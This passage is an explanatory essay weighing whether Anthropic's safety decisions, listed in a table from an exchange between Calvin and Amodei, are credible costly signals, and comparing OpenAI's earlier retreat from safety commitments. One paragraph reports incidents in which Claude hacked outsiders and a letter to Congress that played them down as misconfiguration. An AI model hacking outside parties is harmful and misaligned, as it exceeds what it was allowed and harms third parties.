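### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

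On 19 October 2026, after Anthropic had answered criticism of its leaked draft bill, Calvin listed nine complaints and wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei replied on 21 October with nine costly safety decisions of his own.

Some of these decisions reveal much more about a company's sincerity than others. Even an insincere company would make a sacrifice for safety whenever it expected the publicity to be worth more than what it gave up. A decision is therefore a convincing costly signal only if the company clearly gave up more than it could expect to gain from good publicity.

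| Example | Raised by | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Designing its own chips and buying $500 billion of computing power | Calvin | Ordinary business |
| Using Claude and large amounts of computing power to speed up AI research | Calvin | Ordinary business, though it adds to the race |
| RSP version 3 and the compliance framework | Calvin | A deliberate retreat, which Amodei defends as necessary flexibility |
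| A letter to Congress, the "second place" remark and the draft bill | Calvin | Admitted mistakes |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | Strong costly signal |
| Strict biology safeguards | Amodei | Strong costly signal |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled companies | Amodei | Costly signal, though Anthropic alone can measure the cost |
| Restricting Mythos until June | Amodei | Costly signal with large benefits in publicity |
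| Supporting SB 53, chip export controls and a power to block models | Amodei | Politically risky, but partly in its commercial interest |
| Long public reports on risk | Amodei | Mostly ordinary business, since they cost little and laws now require some of them |
| Giving 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | Amodei | Generous, but not a sign of caution |

The biology safeguards may be the most convincing evidence, because they annoy paying customers every day and attract little praise. The Pentagon dispute brought Anthropic many new users, but the company's leaders could not have counted on that when they risked billions of dollars in revenue.

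Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore took up about half of the eight months before a Chinese developer came close on that skill, which supports Amodei's statement that Anthropic gave up a significant part of its lead. However, Anthropic did not control the whole delay. In late April the White House was blocking its plan to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because officials feared that the government would not get enough use of the model.

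Amodei's reply is weakest on the changes to the RSP. The need for flexibility is a reason to allow exceptions to the promise to pause, but Anthropic could have listed more exceptions and kept the promise. His general defence is fairer, because he accepts that the last three items on Calvin's list could have gone better, and a company that makes hundreds of decisions will get some wrong.

But all three arose from Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, where its influence is supposed to do the most good. The letter to Congress is the most worrying. In it, Anthropic told legislators that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that statement. Officials listen to a frontier lab largely because it knows its own models better than anyone else does. That knowledge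 is much less useful to them if the lab plays down its accidents.

### How OpenAI changed

OpenAI tried a similar strategy earlier. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit everyone. In its 2018 charter, it argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety would not be enough. Anthropic now makes nearly the same case for building frontier models.

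OpenAI then followed the path the drift argument describes. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more capital than donors would give. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Anthropic's Trust might face the same pressure if it opposed the founders, since employees and investors could threaten to leave there too.

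In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, for a similar reason. OpenAI weakened its policy first and Anthropic followed, which is the opposite of a race to the top. Two companies with different leaders and structures made similar retreats, so competition is a better explanation than the character of either company's leaders.

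The companies still differ in other ways, such as how they deal with the Pentagon and with outside evaluators. But Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at the two companies, said publicly when he resigned that both were too focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies delayed work on a new model that autumn, at least partly for safety. Neither has yet had to choose between producing a dangerous model and delaying long enough to fall behind the frontier.
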